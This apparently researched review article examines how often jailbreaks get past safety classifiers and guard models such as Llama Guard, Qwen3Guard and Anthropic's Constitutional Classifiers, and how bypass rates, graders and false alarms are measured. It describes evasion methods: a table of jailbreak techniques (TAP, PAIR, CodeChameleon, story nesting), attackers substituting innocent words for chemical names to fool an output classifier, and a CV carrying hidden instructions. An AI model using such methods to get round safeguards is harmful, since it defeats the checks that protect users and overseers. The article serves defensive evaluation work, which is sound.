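# How often jailbreaks get past the safety classifiers that guard language models

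## What is a safety classifier, and where does it stand around a language model?

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harmfulness so that the software around it can block text that scores too high. Companies that build products on large language models place these classifiers around the main model. One may read what the user sends and another what the model writes back, while some read both together. The main model's developer also trains it to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon, but users get round that training often enough that many developers want a second barrier. A jailbreak is a prompt written to obtain an answer the safeguards should prevent. Where classifiers are in place, it has to get past both the classifiers and the model.

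Researchers who attack safety classifiers have reported success rates from almost zero to almost 100%. The results vary partly because the term "safety classifier" covers systems that process different text, at different times, and sometimes for different purposes.

### From a text to a score to a block

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is an early example. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built it from an ordinary language model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained the model further on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house attack testers had labelled. Language models retrained in this way to classify text are called guard models, and they are usually released for others to download.

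Llama Guard takes as input a numbered list of forbidden categories with a description of each, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's side or the model's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line naming the relevant categories. Because a language model produces each word by giving every candidate a probability, the probability of the first word also serves as the score.

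Clear cases score near the ends of the scale. Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* shows a later detector scoring a greeting at 0.001 and a text that tells the model to disregard its instructions at 1.000. Plenty of real traffic scores in between, so somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the classifier treats a text as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold at which a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. A lower threshold would have caught more harmful text but also stopped more innocent users.

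Some classifiers let the operator set the cutoff by category instead of by number. The guard models in Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sort text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator chooses whether to treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Scores run from 0 to 100, and both misses and false alarms lower them. On one public set of prompts, the largest model scores 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On another set, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The labels in the two sets reflect different ideas of what counts as harmful.

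A single threshold also works badly when the classifier scores an answer that the model is still writing. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one odd token can produce a spike in the score. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) therefore stop the answer when one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. They decided against requiring a long run of high scores because such a rule can never fire on a harmful answer of a few words. They add that benchmarks would hardly show this failure, since few test sets contain answers that short.

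### Meaning and vocabulary

A simpler alternative to a safety classifier is a list of forbidden words or patterns. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences, say such rules are fast and transparent, but expect them to falter as soon as an attack departs from the known patterns. A filter on the word "bomb", for example, blocks a historian asking about a wartime bomb but misses anyone who uses another word.

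A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of using such a list. Developers want its score to depend on what a text asks for or provides, regardless of wording, but achieving this takes work. The Qwen team paired a request about making a bomb with a request about making a cake so that the shared phrasing would not affect the verdict. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier for user requests, include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary and differ only in intent.

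Builders want safety classifiers to judge meaning, but not every classifier does, and some still react to individual words. Lenin and colleagues describe false alarms over "crack" for a pastry, "coke" for the drink and "shoot" for taking photographs. They also found that a classifier could do well in training by looking at the question and ignoring the answer, because 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe answers in their first training set were harmful from the first token. To test for this, they gave the classifier pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe. It handled 13.9% of the pairs correctly. A second round of training, on 106,043 answers built around the classifier's failures, raised its average score on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6.

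### One request through the pipeline

Inan and colleagues illustrate their classifier with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America. The input check runs first and passes the question, which falls under none of the forbidden categories. The request then goes to the main model, which answers or refuses according to its own training. If the model recommends stealing a tiger from a zoo, the output check flags the reply as criminal planning, and the user gets a stock refusal instead.

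The input check made no mistake here, because the harm was in the answer and could not have been detected from the question. Lenin and colleagues give a more worrying case of the same kind, in which the answer to an innocent question about pesticide toxicity turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs. The opposite also happens, when a plainly harmful request gets past the input check but the model declines to answer.

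Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt and LLM the main model. An attack on this system fully succeeds only when three things hold for the same attempt:

- the input filter does not flag the prompt;
- the output filter does not flag the answer;
- a grader, the person or model that decides such things in a test, finds the answer harmful and in line with what the attacker wanted.

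Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. A prompt obscure enough to pass the input filter may also confuse the main model into giving a useless reply, and a clear, detailed answer is easy for the output filter to recognise. Xin and colleagues complain that earlier evaluations tested the main model alone, which leaves the grader's verdict as the only condition. Wang and colleagues require a jailbreak to pass one filter, at either the input or the output, as well as the grader. All of these are legitimate measures, but passing one filter is easier than passing two.

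### What each design reads

Most published guard models check text only once it is finished. If a chatbot displays its answer word by word, the operator must either hold back the whole answer until the verdict arrives or risk the user reading harmful text before it is flagged. Qwen3Guard therefore comes in two versions. One reads a completed prompt or answer and writes out a verdict, as Llama Guard does, and the other scores each token as it appears. Guard models also vary in size, which matters because the operator pays to run the classifier on every message it checks. *GLiGuard* (2026) compares a guard model of 0.3 billion parameters with others of 7 to 27 billion.

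A general-purpose model can do the same work without any special training, if the operator asks it whether a text is harmful. Xin and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 and o3, two of OpenAI's models. The attraction lies in what such a model has in front of it. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, a traditional classifier never sees the policy it enforces and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. The models announced there read a written policy together with the text and reason about how one applies to the other, so the operator can change the rules by editing a document. (OpenAI did fine-tune them for this, which puts them somewhere between a guard model and a general one.)

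The reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computing. In some of its launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing on it, and the company acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In areas such as biology, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant text and sends only that to the reasoning model, which therefore never checks anything the small classifiers miss.

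BERT-style detectors, small language models that label text but don't generate any, are at the other end of the range. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes two of them, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. They take no policy or task description, and they label each text "benign" or "malicious". They can read at most 512 tokens at a time, which is a few hundred words. Meta advises operators to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel, so no single scan covers the whole prompt.

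*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described an Anthropic system in which one classifier read the request and another read the answer. At every token, the second classifier estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer once the estimate crossed the threshold. Both classifiers learned from artificial examples that a language model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, the "constitution" of the title.

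But the output classifier read the answer without the question. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers exploited this by having the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the answer against it, in batches of tokens, as the model writes. It cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, and it resisted human attackers better in tests. Other classifiers also use the question when judging the answer. Llama Guard reads the user's question when it assesses a reply, and HaloGuard 2.0 takes the prompt as context, though it scores only the answer.

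A probe takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. This adds very little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

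The probe was the first stage of a cascade. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning in December 2025, it screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger exchange classifier. The system then combined the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. A probe needs access to the main model's internals, so a company that only uses a model through an online interface cannot add one.

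### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the safeguards forbid. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material that the model will read for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also separates the two attacks in its taxonomy. It defines jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompting for misuse, while indirect injection depends on the attacker's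 ability to alter outside sources.

The difference greatly affects what a classifier can catch. A classifier that checks for harmful content has nothing to flag in the CV, because approving a job candidate breaks no rule about weapons or drugs. A polite, direct request for a poison recipe would get past a detector that checks only for attempts to override instructions. Meta says its current detector is of this second type and labels a prompt malicious if it tries to supersede earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful.

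Earlier labels were less clear. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the first Prompt Guard had separate categories for direct jailbreaks and indirect injections. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that it classed "hello!" as an injection. Prompt Guard's developers told the researchers that the "jailbreak" label was closer to the usual meaning of prompt injection, and the researchers used that label as a stand-in. Meta dropped the injection label from the second version because the category had proved too broad to be useful.

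Some developers avoid this confusion by leaving both kinds of attack to dedicated models. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) takes this approach. Xin and colleagues instead tested PromptGuard and InjecGuard, a detector trained to tell injected prompts from benign ones, against jailbreaks alongside Llama Guard. This is reasonable, since many jailbreaks contain an attempt to override instructions. But the resulting figure measures how often a jailbreak resembles such an attempt, not how often the detector recognises a harmful request.

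### Fixed prompts and determined attackers

The tests behind the published rates also differ in how much freedom they give the attacker. A static test uses a fixed set of prompts made without reference to the classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the classifier. Meta's model card lists adaptive attacks among the limitations of its detector. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks because a novice attempting a long technical process needs reliable answers to many questions and cannot tell which answers are wrong.

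## What does a reported bypass rate count?

"Bypass rate" is a loose term for any measure of how often harmful material gets past a classifier, and a single experiment can yield several. Suppose researchers send 200 harmful prompts to a chatbot that has one classifier checking prompts and another checking answers. The first classifier blocks 150 prompts and lets 50 through. The model refuses 20 of those 50 and answers the other 30. The second classifier blocks 18 of the answers and lets 12 through. A grader judges 8 of those 12 harmful and the other 4 too vague or muddled to help anyone.

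| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of the input check | 50 of 200 prompts | 25% |
| Share of prompts with an answer delivered | 12 of 200 prompts | 6% |
| Attack success rate | 8 of 200 prompts | 4% |
| Success among prompts that passed the input check | 8 of 50 prompts | 16% |

All four figures are correct. The company that runs the chatbot could truthfully advertise 4%, and a researcher who tested only the input check could truthfully report 25%. The 16% is more useful to anyone who expects attackers to learn how to pass the input check, because it reflects how well the rest of the system stops them.

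Xin and colleagues also use the pass rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a filter flags neither at the input nor at the output. This includes requests that the model refused, because a refusal contains nothing harmful for an output filter to flag. In the example, the 20 refusals and 12 delivered answers give a pass rate of 32 in 200, coincidentally 16% again. In practice, the pass rate can be much higher than the share of requests that get a harmful answer. For one attack on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, their grader found no harmful answers, yet OpenAI's moderation filter had a pass rate of 27%. The filter's detection rate at the output was zero because there were no harmful answers to detect.

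Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured blocking and success separately. One of their seven defences is a simple statistic that flags odd strings of tokens. It blocked none of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, so its miss rate was 100%, but only 7% of attempts ended in a harmful answer because the model itself refused most of the requests. They then wrapped the same requests in fluent text that an automated search had found. The statistic again blocked nothing, so its miss rate was still 100%, but the attack success rate rose to 74%.

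The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of measure. Sharma and colleagues ran two tests on Claude models that had refusal training but no classifiers, and the attack success rate was about 14% in the first and 86% in the second. The first test used a random sample of what paid attackers had sent. Even a model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of that sample, probably because the attackers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers. The second test used only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a model with no refusal training. The model versions and grading rules also differed, but leaving out failed attacks naturally raises the rate.

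Some test prompts aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 prompts from an earlier evaluation of jailbreaks and found questions such as how to do well on adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A test built on such prompts records a miss when a classifier correctly lets an acceptable question through.

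Cunningham and colleagues instead report vulnerabilities per thousand queries. They count an attack method as a high-risk vulnerability if it draws sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and they divide the number of such methods by the number of queries the attackers sent. Anthropic's older pair of classifiers had 13 in about 695,000 queries, or 0.019 per thousand. This does not mean that an attack has a 0.002% chance of getting through, because the queries include all the experimenting that led up to each method, and an attacker who has found one of the 13 can use it repeatedly.

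### Repeated attempts

In the invented test, every prompt gets one try. Real attackers can usually try again, up to a limit called the query budget, which is the number of attempts they can make. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 2% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

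But a 2% success rate can also mean that two requests in 100 always get through and the other 98 never do. The rate is then still 2% after 100 tries per request. One try per request isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

Most systems probably lie somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success varies from request to request and follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N, the share of requests on which at least one try succeeds is then approximately

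1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of succeeding on any one try, so extra tries help slowly. If α is 0.4, each tenfold increase in tries cuts the share of requests still holding out to about 40% of what it was. If α is 0.1, the same increase only cuts it to about 79%. With α at 0.1 and β at 4.9, the average chance per try is again 2%, and 100 tries succeed on about 27% of requests, far from both 87% and 2%.

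The model can estimate the results of large, expensive tests from smaller ones. From 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt was less successful than another attack on the first try but more successful by the fifteenth.

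Comparisons between attacks are misleading when one gets more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published result in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. The study sampled one answer per request for the established attack but 392 for the new one, and counted a success if the most promising of the 392 was harmful. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time.

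Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment, taking 49 answers per request at each of 49 settings that varied how randomly the model chose its words. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with the randomness. More randomness reduced the chance of success for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above it, which is often enough to produce a success over many tries. They also sent plain harmful prompts, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each. For 83% of the prompts, at least one of the 50 answers counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different grader.

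A rate of zero on one try is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to four small open models and took one answer to each, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. All four models scored 0%. The researchers then estimated how likely each model was to give a harmful answer if it sometimes chose less likely tokens. The estimate was about 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for Mistral-7B. Finally, they put the requests into 18 known jailbreak templates, sampled 100 answers for each combination and counted a request as broken if any of its answers was harmful. Three of the four models went from 0% to 100%.

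These experiments tested models, and repeated attempts work differently against a separate classifier. An input check normally gives the same text the same score every time, so resending a prompt it has blocked is unlikely to help. The attacker has to change the wording or, if only the output check blocked the attempt, hope that the model phrases its next answer differently. Those tries are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier that detects one version of a request will often detect the next. The 87% is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

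### Thresholds and false alarms

An operator can bring any classifier's miss rate to zero by setting the threshold low enough to block everything, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. Xin and colleagues measured both rates for six filters, using 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. They did not apply a jailbreak to any of the prompts.

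| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 95% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 93% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 93% |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 77% | 5% | 86% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 70% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 50% |

(GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and looks at how training on that pair would adjust a language model's parameters. Harmful prompts tend to produce a recognisable pattern.)

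Prompt Guard caught every harmful prompt only because it flagged every prompt, including the harmless ones. For the same reason, the fact that it flags nearly every jailbreak in the study's main test is little evidence that it can detect them. The comparison between Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation filter is more informative. Their false-alarm rates are one percentage point apart, but Llama Guard misses 4% of the harmful prompts and the moderation filter misses 23%. The reasoning model o3 misses only 1% but flags more than twice as many harmless prompts as Llama Guard, so whether it is the better choice depends on how much harm a missed prompt could do.

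The harmless prompts in this test were difficult to classify. They included requests for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, a poem about the Holocaust, and instructions for remotely accessing a cash machine, the last of which some operators would want flagged.

Half the prompts in the test were harmful, but most people who use a chatbot don't ask for anything harmful. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that Llama Guard still catches 96% of harmful requests and flags 6% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would catch 960 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flag 59,940 harmless ones, so more than 98% of its alarms would be false. Everyday traffic contains fewer borderline questions than the test did, which should reduce false alarms. Still, a large service needs a false-alarm rate far below 6%.

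Anthropic's published figures are in that lower range. Sharma and colleagues report that their improved classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for the later system. If each conversation or query counts as one request, that is 3,800 additional refusals per million requests for the first system and 500 refusals per million for the second. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues first gave to attackers refused about 44% of traffic, or 440,000 requests per million, because they had set its thresholds to prioritize robustness. For the improved version, they searched for the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within several limits on false alarms. One limit allowed refusals of multi-turn WildChat conversations to rise by at most half a percentage point.

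The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement, because the two studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues measured how many more of 5,000 conversations ended in a refusal after they added the classifiers, so 0.38% is 19 more refusals. Cunningham and colleagues divided flagged queries by all queries. At their rate, a conversation of ten queries would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one flag if flags were independent. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a system with the older pair of classifiers on production traffic, where it refused 0.073% of queries. By that comparison, the newer design reduced refusals from 730 to 500 per million queries. Both studies' figures also include any correct refusals.

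A threshold that gives one false-alarm rate on one collection of texts may give a different rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for 0.1% on WildChat, but on production traffic the older pair of classifiers refused 0.073% and their first exchange classifier refused 0.038%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activations, deals with this by setting each threshold twice, once on 200 prompts from a curated collection and once on prompts from real users, and each time measuring false alarms on fresh prompts from the same source.

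Operators can do little to adjust some classifiers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model that reasons before it gives a verdict. After it reasons, 99.8% of its scores are at zero or one, so moving the threshold between those values changes almost nothing. When the researchers held false alarms to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) warns that overall accuracy and similar averages often hide how a classifier performs at such low false-alarm rates.

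### Graders and their mistakes

An attack success rate also depends on the grader, which in most studies is a language model, because human graders are slow and expensive. Its mistakes affect the rate in a predictable way. Let a be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the grader recognises, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. The reported rate will on average be

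t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful answers half the time. A grader labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it reports an attack success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that it labels 76% of the first system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones as harmful. Out of 100 answers, it therefore counts 38 harmful answers and 8 harmless ones as successful attacks. For the second system, the rates are 90% and 30%, so it counts 45 harmful answers and 15 harmless ones.

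False positives distort the results most when attacks rarely succeed. If one answer in 100 is harmful and the grader wrongly marks 5% of the rest as harmful, the reported rate will be about 6%, and most of that is error. A classifier limits this error because researchers can count a blocked text as a failed attack without using a grader. In the invented test at the start of this section, the grader saw only 12 answers, so whatever its errors, the reported attack success rate would have been between 0% and 6%.

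Some graders also err by refusing to grade. The language model that Alotaibi and Ahmed used returned a refusal instead of a score for 240 of 8,003 responses, most of which came from the attack that succeeded most often. A second grader from another developer scored all 240 and found 167 of them harmful. If the researchers had counted the refusals as failed attacks, they would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for every defence except the guard model, which had blocked almost everything before the grader saw it.

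The first grader also gave different verdicts in 4.7% of cases when it judged the same response twice, so Alotaibi and Ahmed took the majority of five verdicts on each response. One of the two authors then labelled 618 responses without seeing the verdicts, mostly ones on which the grader had given conflicting verdicts or declined to judge. The author judged 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Replacing the grader's labels with the author's raised the attack success rate by up to 6 points, depending on the defence. These discrepancies are too small to undermine the study's main contrast, between 74% with no defence and 3% with the guard model, but they could easily obscure a difference of a few points between two weaker defences.

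*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found errors in the other direction. An automated grader had called 6,642 model answers to attack prompts harmful, but human reviewers agreed about only 1,437 of them. Four other automated graders did little better than chance when given equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers from this collection. The collection is unusually hard to grade because it leaves out plain refusals, which almost any grader gets right. It also can't show how many harmful answers the first grader missed, because people never reviewed the answers that grader had called harmless. Together, the two studies suggest that automated graders err in both directions, and that the direction depends on which answers researchers check.

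Repeated attempts make a false success more likely, because the grader can err on each extra answer. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, then 100 tries will produce at least one false success 63% of the time, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. In the paper's main example, an attack that relies on a very large number of tries had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one.

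### How much help an answer gives

People can also disagree about what a harmful answer is. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked at whether the model had gone along with the request, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. This is a sensible test of whether a model refuses, but a weaker measure of danger. *Beyond AUROC* reports a similar problem with two widely used benchmarks. Its researchers checked the labels by hand and found that they did not reliably track harm that someone could act on. They therefore describe their results as the detection of attack prompts and make no claim about how many harmful answers the detectors would prevent.

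Rubric grading measures how much usable detail an answer contains. In Sharma and colleagues' version, a model without refusal training first answers the forbidden question several times. A language model then turns those answers into a rubric, a list of the key points that a full answer would contain. A grader gives the answer being tested one point for each item it covers, and the researchers compare the total with the average score of the unrestricted answers. In their published example, an answer in French scores 6 out of 12.

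A reported bypass rate also depends on the score an answer needs to count as a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues paid attackers for answers that reached half the unrestricted model's score. In a later automated test, an answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics, including at least two harmful ones, and address the original question. Nine of the attackers' reports answered more than six of the ten target questions when half the unrestricted model's detail was enough, but none answered more than five when the answers had to match that model's detail.

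Attackers can also exploit the grading rubric. In the Anthropic study, some drew out very long answers, which scored points through volume. Others reworded questions to sound innocent and scored points for general technical knowledge. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the most successful attackers mainly exploited the grading rather than defeating the classifiers. A developer has an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with their admission that the rubric had trouble telling ordinary knowledge from information that would help someone build a weapon. If they are right, the study's count of successful attacks is too high.

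A classifier that checks an answer while the model is writing it creates the opposite risk. In one test, Cunningham and colleagues graded the whole answer for harmfulness but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the text at any point. An answer cut off near the end would therefore count as fully stopped, even though the user might already have read most of it. They acknowledge that this may make the attack success rate look lower than it is.

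## How often do known jailbreaks get past published guard models?

Researchers designed most published jailbreaks to overcome a model's refusal training, not a separate classifier. Xin and colleagues tested how well these attacks work when a filter checks both the prompt and the answer. They disguised 417 harmful requests from five existing benchmarks with ten published attacks and sent them to seven models (five small open ones, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), though they did not try every attack on every model. They used GPT-4 to grade the answers and ran six filters on the same prompts and answers. The main experiment was a static test, meaning that none of its attacks took the filters into account.

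The open model Mistral-7B produced the most harmful answers. Its results show what two of the filters added.

| Attack | How it disguises the request | Harmful answers with no filter | Pass rate with Llama Guard | Pass rate with OpenAI's moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | A second model rewrites it, keeping the best of several versions | 98% | 8% | 28% |
| PAIR | A second model rewrites one version repeatedly | 94% | 9% | 18% |
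| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm varies words and sentences | 98% | 13% | 37% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewording, then nesting inside another task | 85% | 7% | 25% |
| DrAttack | Splitting into innocent-looking parts | 67% | 26% | 29% |
| DeepInception | Stories within stories | 52% | 10% | 37% |
| AdvPrompter | A trained model adds a readable ending | 46% | 6% | 31% |
| CodeChameleon | Encoding inside a programming task | 42% | 20% | 64% |

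TAP drew a harmful answer from the model in 98% of attempts, but only 8% of attempts escaped detection with Llama Guard in place. Some of those undetected attempts may have produced nothing harmful, so the share that both escaped detection and drew a harmful answer is at most 8%. It is at least 6%, because only 2% of all attempts failed to draw a harmful answer. Llama Guard's input check accounted for most of the reduction. On its own it left 12% of attempts both undetected and successful, and the output check removed at least another four points.

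The limits on the rate of full success are much wider for an attack that often fails against the model itself. CodeChameleon drew harmful answers from Llama-2-7B in 19% of attempts, but 81% of attempts passed OpenAI's filter. At least three quarters of the attempts that passed had therefore produced a refusal or a useless answer, and between zero and 19% of all attempts both passed the filter and produced a harmful answer.

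Some of the published pass rates can't be right. In one case, the paper reports an input detection rate of 100% for Prompt Guard and a pass rate of 57%, but an attempt passes only if the input check misses it, so the pass rate must be zero. The Llama Guard and OpenAI figures for Mistral-7B don't have this problem.

The choice of filter mattered at least as much as the choice of attack. On GPT-4o, CodeChameleon drew harmful answers in 71% of attempts. Its pass rate there was 2% with o3 as the filter, 13% with Llama Guard, 41% with OpenAI's moderation filter and 100% with GradSafe. GradSafe, which reads only prompts, caught 97% of the harmful requests when they were undisguised, but it caught none on any of the seven models once CodeChameleon had encoded them.

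The share of jailbreaks that got past Llama Guard ranged from zero to 48%. The zeros came from a confusingly named attack, Adaptive, that worked on 99% of requests to an unfiltered Mistral-7B. Xin and colleagues explain that even ordinary filters recognise such prompts because their purpose is barely disguised. The 48% came from PAIR against GPT-4o. No more than 9% of jailbreaks got past o3, but it had the 14% false-alarm rate on difficult harmless prompts and cost about one US cent per exchange.

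Xin and colleagues conclude that filters are currently winning against published jailbreaks. That is a fair reading of their data for attacks used exactly as published, but an attack they revised in response to OpenAI's filter did far better than the standard version. There is also some doubt about which version of Llama Guard they tested, because their paper describes the original from 2023, built on Llama 2, but links to the download page of Llama Guard 3.

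### New prompts

A guard model's developers can train on published jailbreaks, so a guard that does well on well-known prompts may still do poorly on new ones. Young (2025) tried to measure this difference in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* by testing ten guard models, without a main model, on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and included jailbreaks that people had shared online, plainly harmful requests and ordinary conversation. The other 145 were new, and most presented a request as business, academic research or customer service.

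Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B came first overall. It labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young concludes that benchmark scores for guard models may be misleading.

Those percentages are accuracies, the share of all prompts that a guard labels correctly. Accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, and about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones (10 out of 145). A guard that called every prompt safe would score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second. It would seem much worse on new prompts, even though it missed every harmful prompt in both sets.

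Young does not report separate miss rates for the public and new prompts, but the paper's other figures allow close estimates. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or 767. It labelled 49 of the new prompts correctly, and at most 10 of those were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts. The other 718 to 728 prompts it caught were among the 800 public harmful ones. It therefore missed about 10% of the public harmful prompts and between 64% and 71% of the new ones. The same calculation works for other guards.

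| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Implied miss rate, public | Implied miss rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 9–10% | 64–71% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 15–16% | 56–63% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 17–18% | 50–57% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 51–52% | 74–81% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 47–54% |
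| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 78–79% | 73–81% |

The three most accurate guards showed a large and genuine decline outside the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy also fell, by 26 points, but mostly because the public set included 500 harmless prompts and this guard lets almost every harmless prompt through. It missed nearly four fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets. Young singles out IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for having the smallest gap in accuracy between the two sets, and the implied miss rates are also similar, at about half the harmful prompts in each. But it also flagged about a third of the harmless prompts, so few operators would choose it on this evidence.

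These miss rates include replies with no readable verdict. Some guards occasionally answered the prompt instead of judging it. Young's automated check found such replies in 13.6% of Nemotron's output and 11.1% of Granite Guardian 3.2's. One was a complete fake news article, which the prompt had asked for. The surrounding software determines whether a failure like this lets the request through, and it could block any request that doesn't get a clear "safe".

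### Is contamination the explanation?

Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts, a problem known as contamination, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. A guard that has memorised a prompt can label it correctly without being able to recognise similar new prompts. That would explain Qwen3Guard's results, but several other explanations would also fit.

The new prompts also differed in kind from the old ones. JailbreakBench, one of the public collections, consists of direct requests for things like a phishing email, while many of the new prompts never state a harmful aim. Young's results by category suggest that this difference matters a great deal. Averaged over all ten guards, the miss rate was between 8% and 24% on JailbreakBench's categories and 46% on the jailbreaks that people had shared online. It was between 74% and 88% on the five categories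 of new prompts that Young reports separately. JailbreakBench and the shared jailbreaks had both been public for well over a year, so developers could have trained on either. The high miss rate on the shared jailbreaks suggests that being public isn't enough to make a prompt easy to catch.

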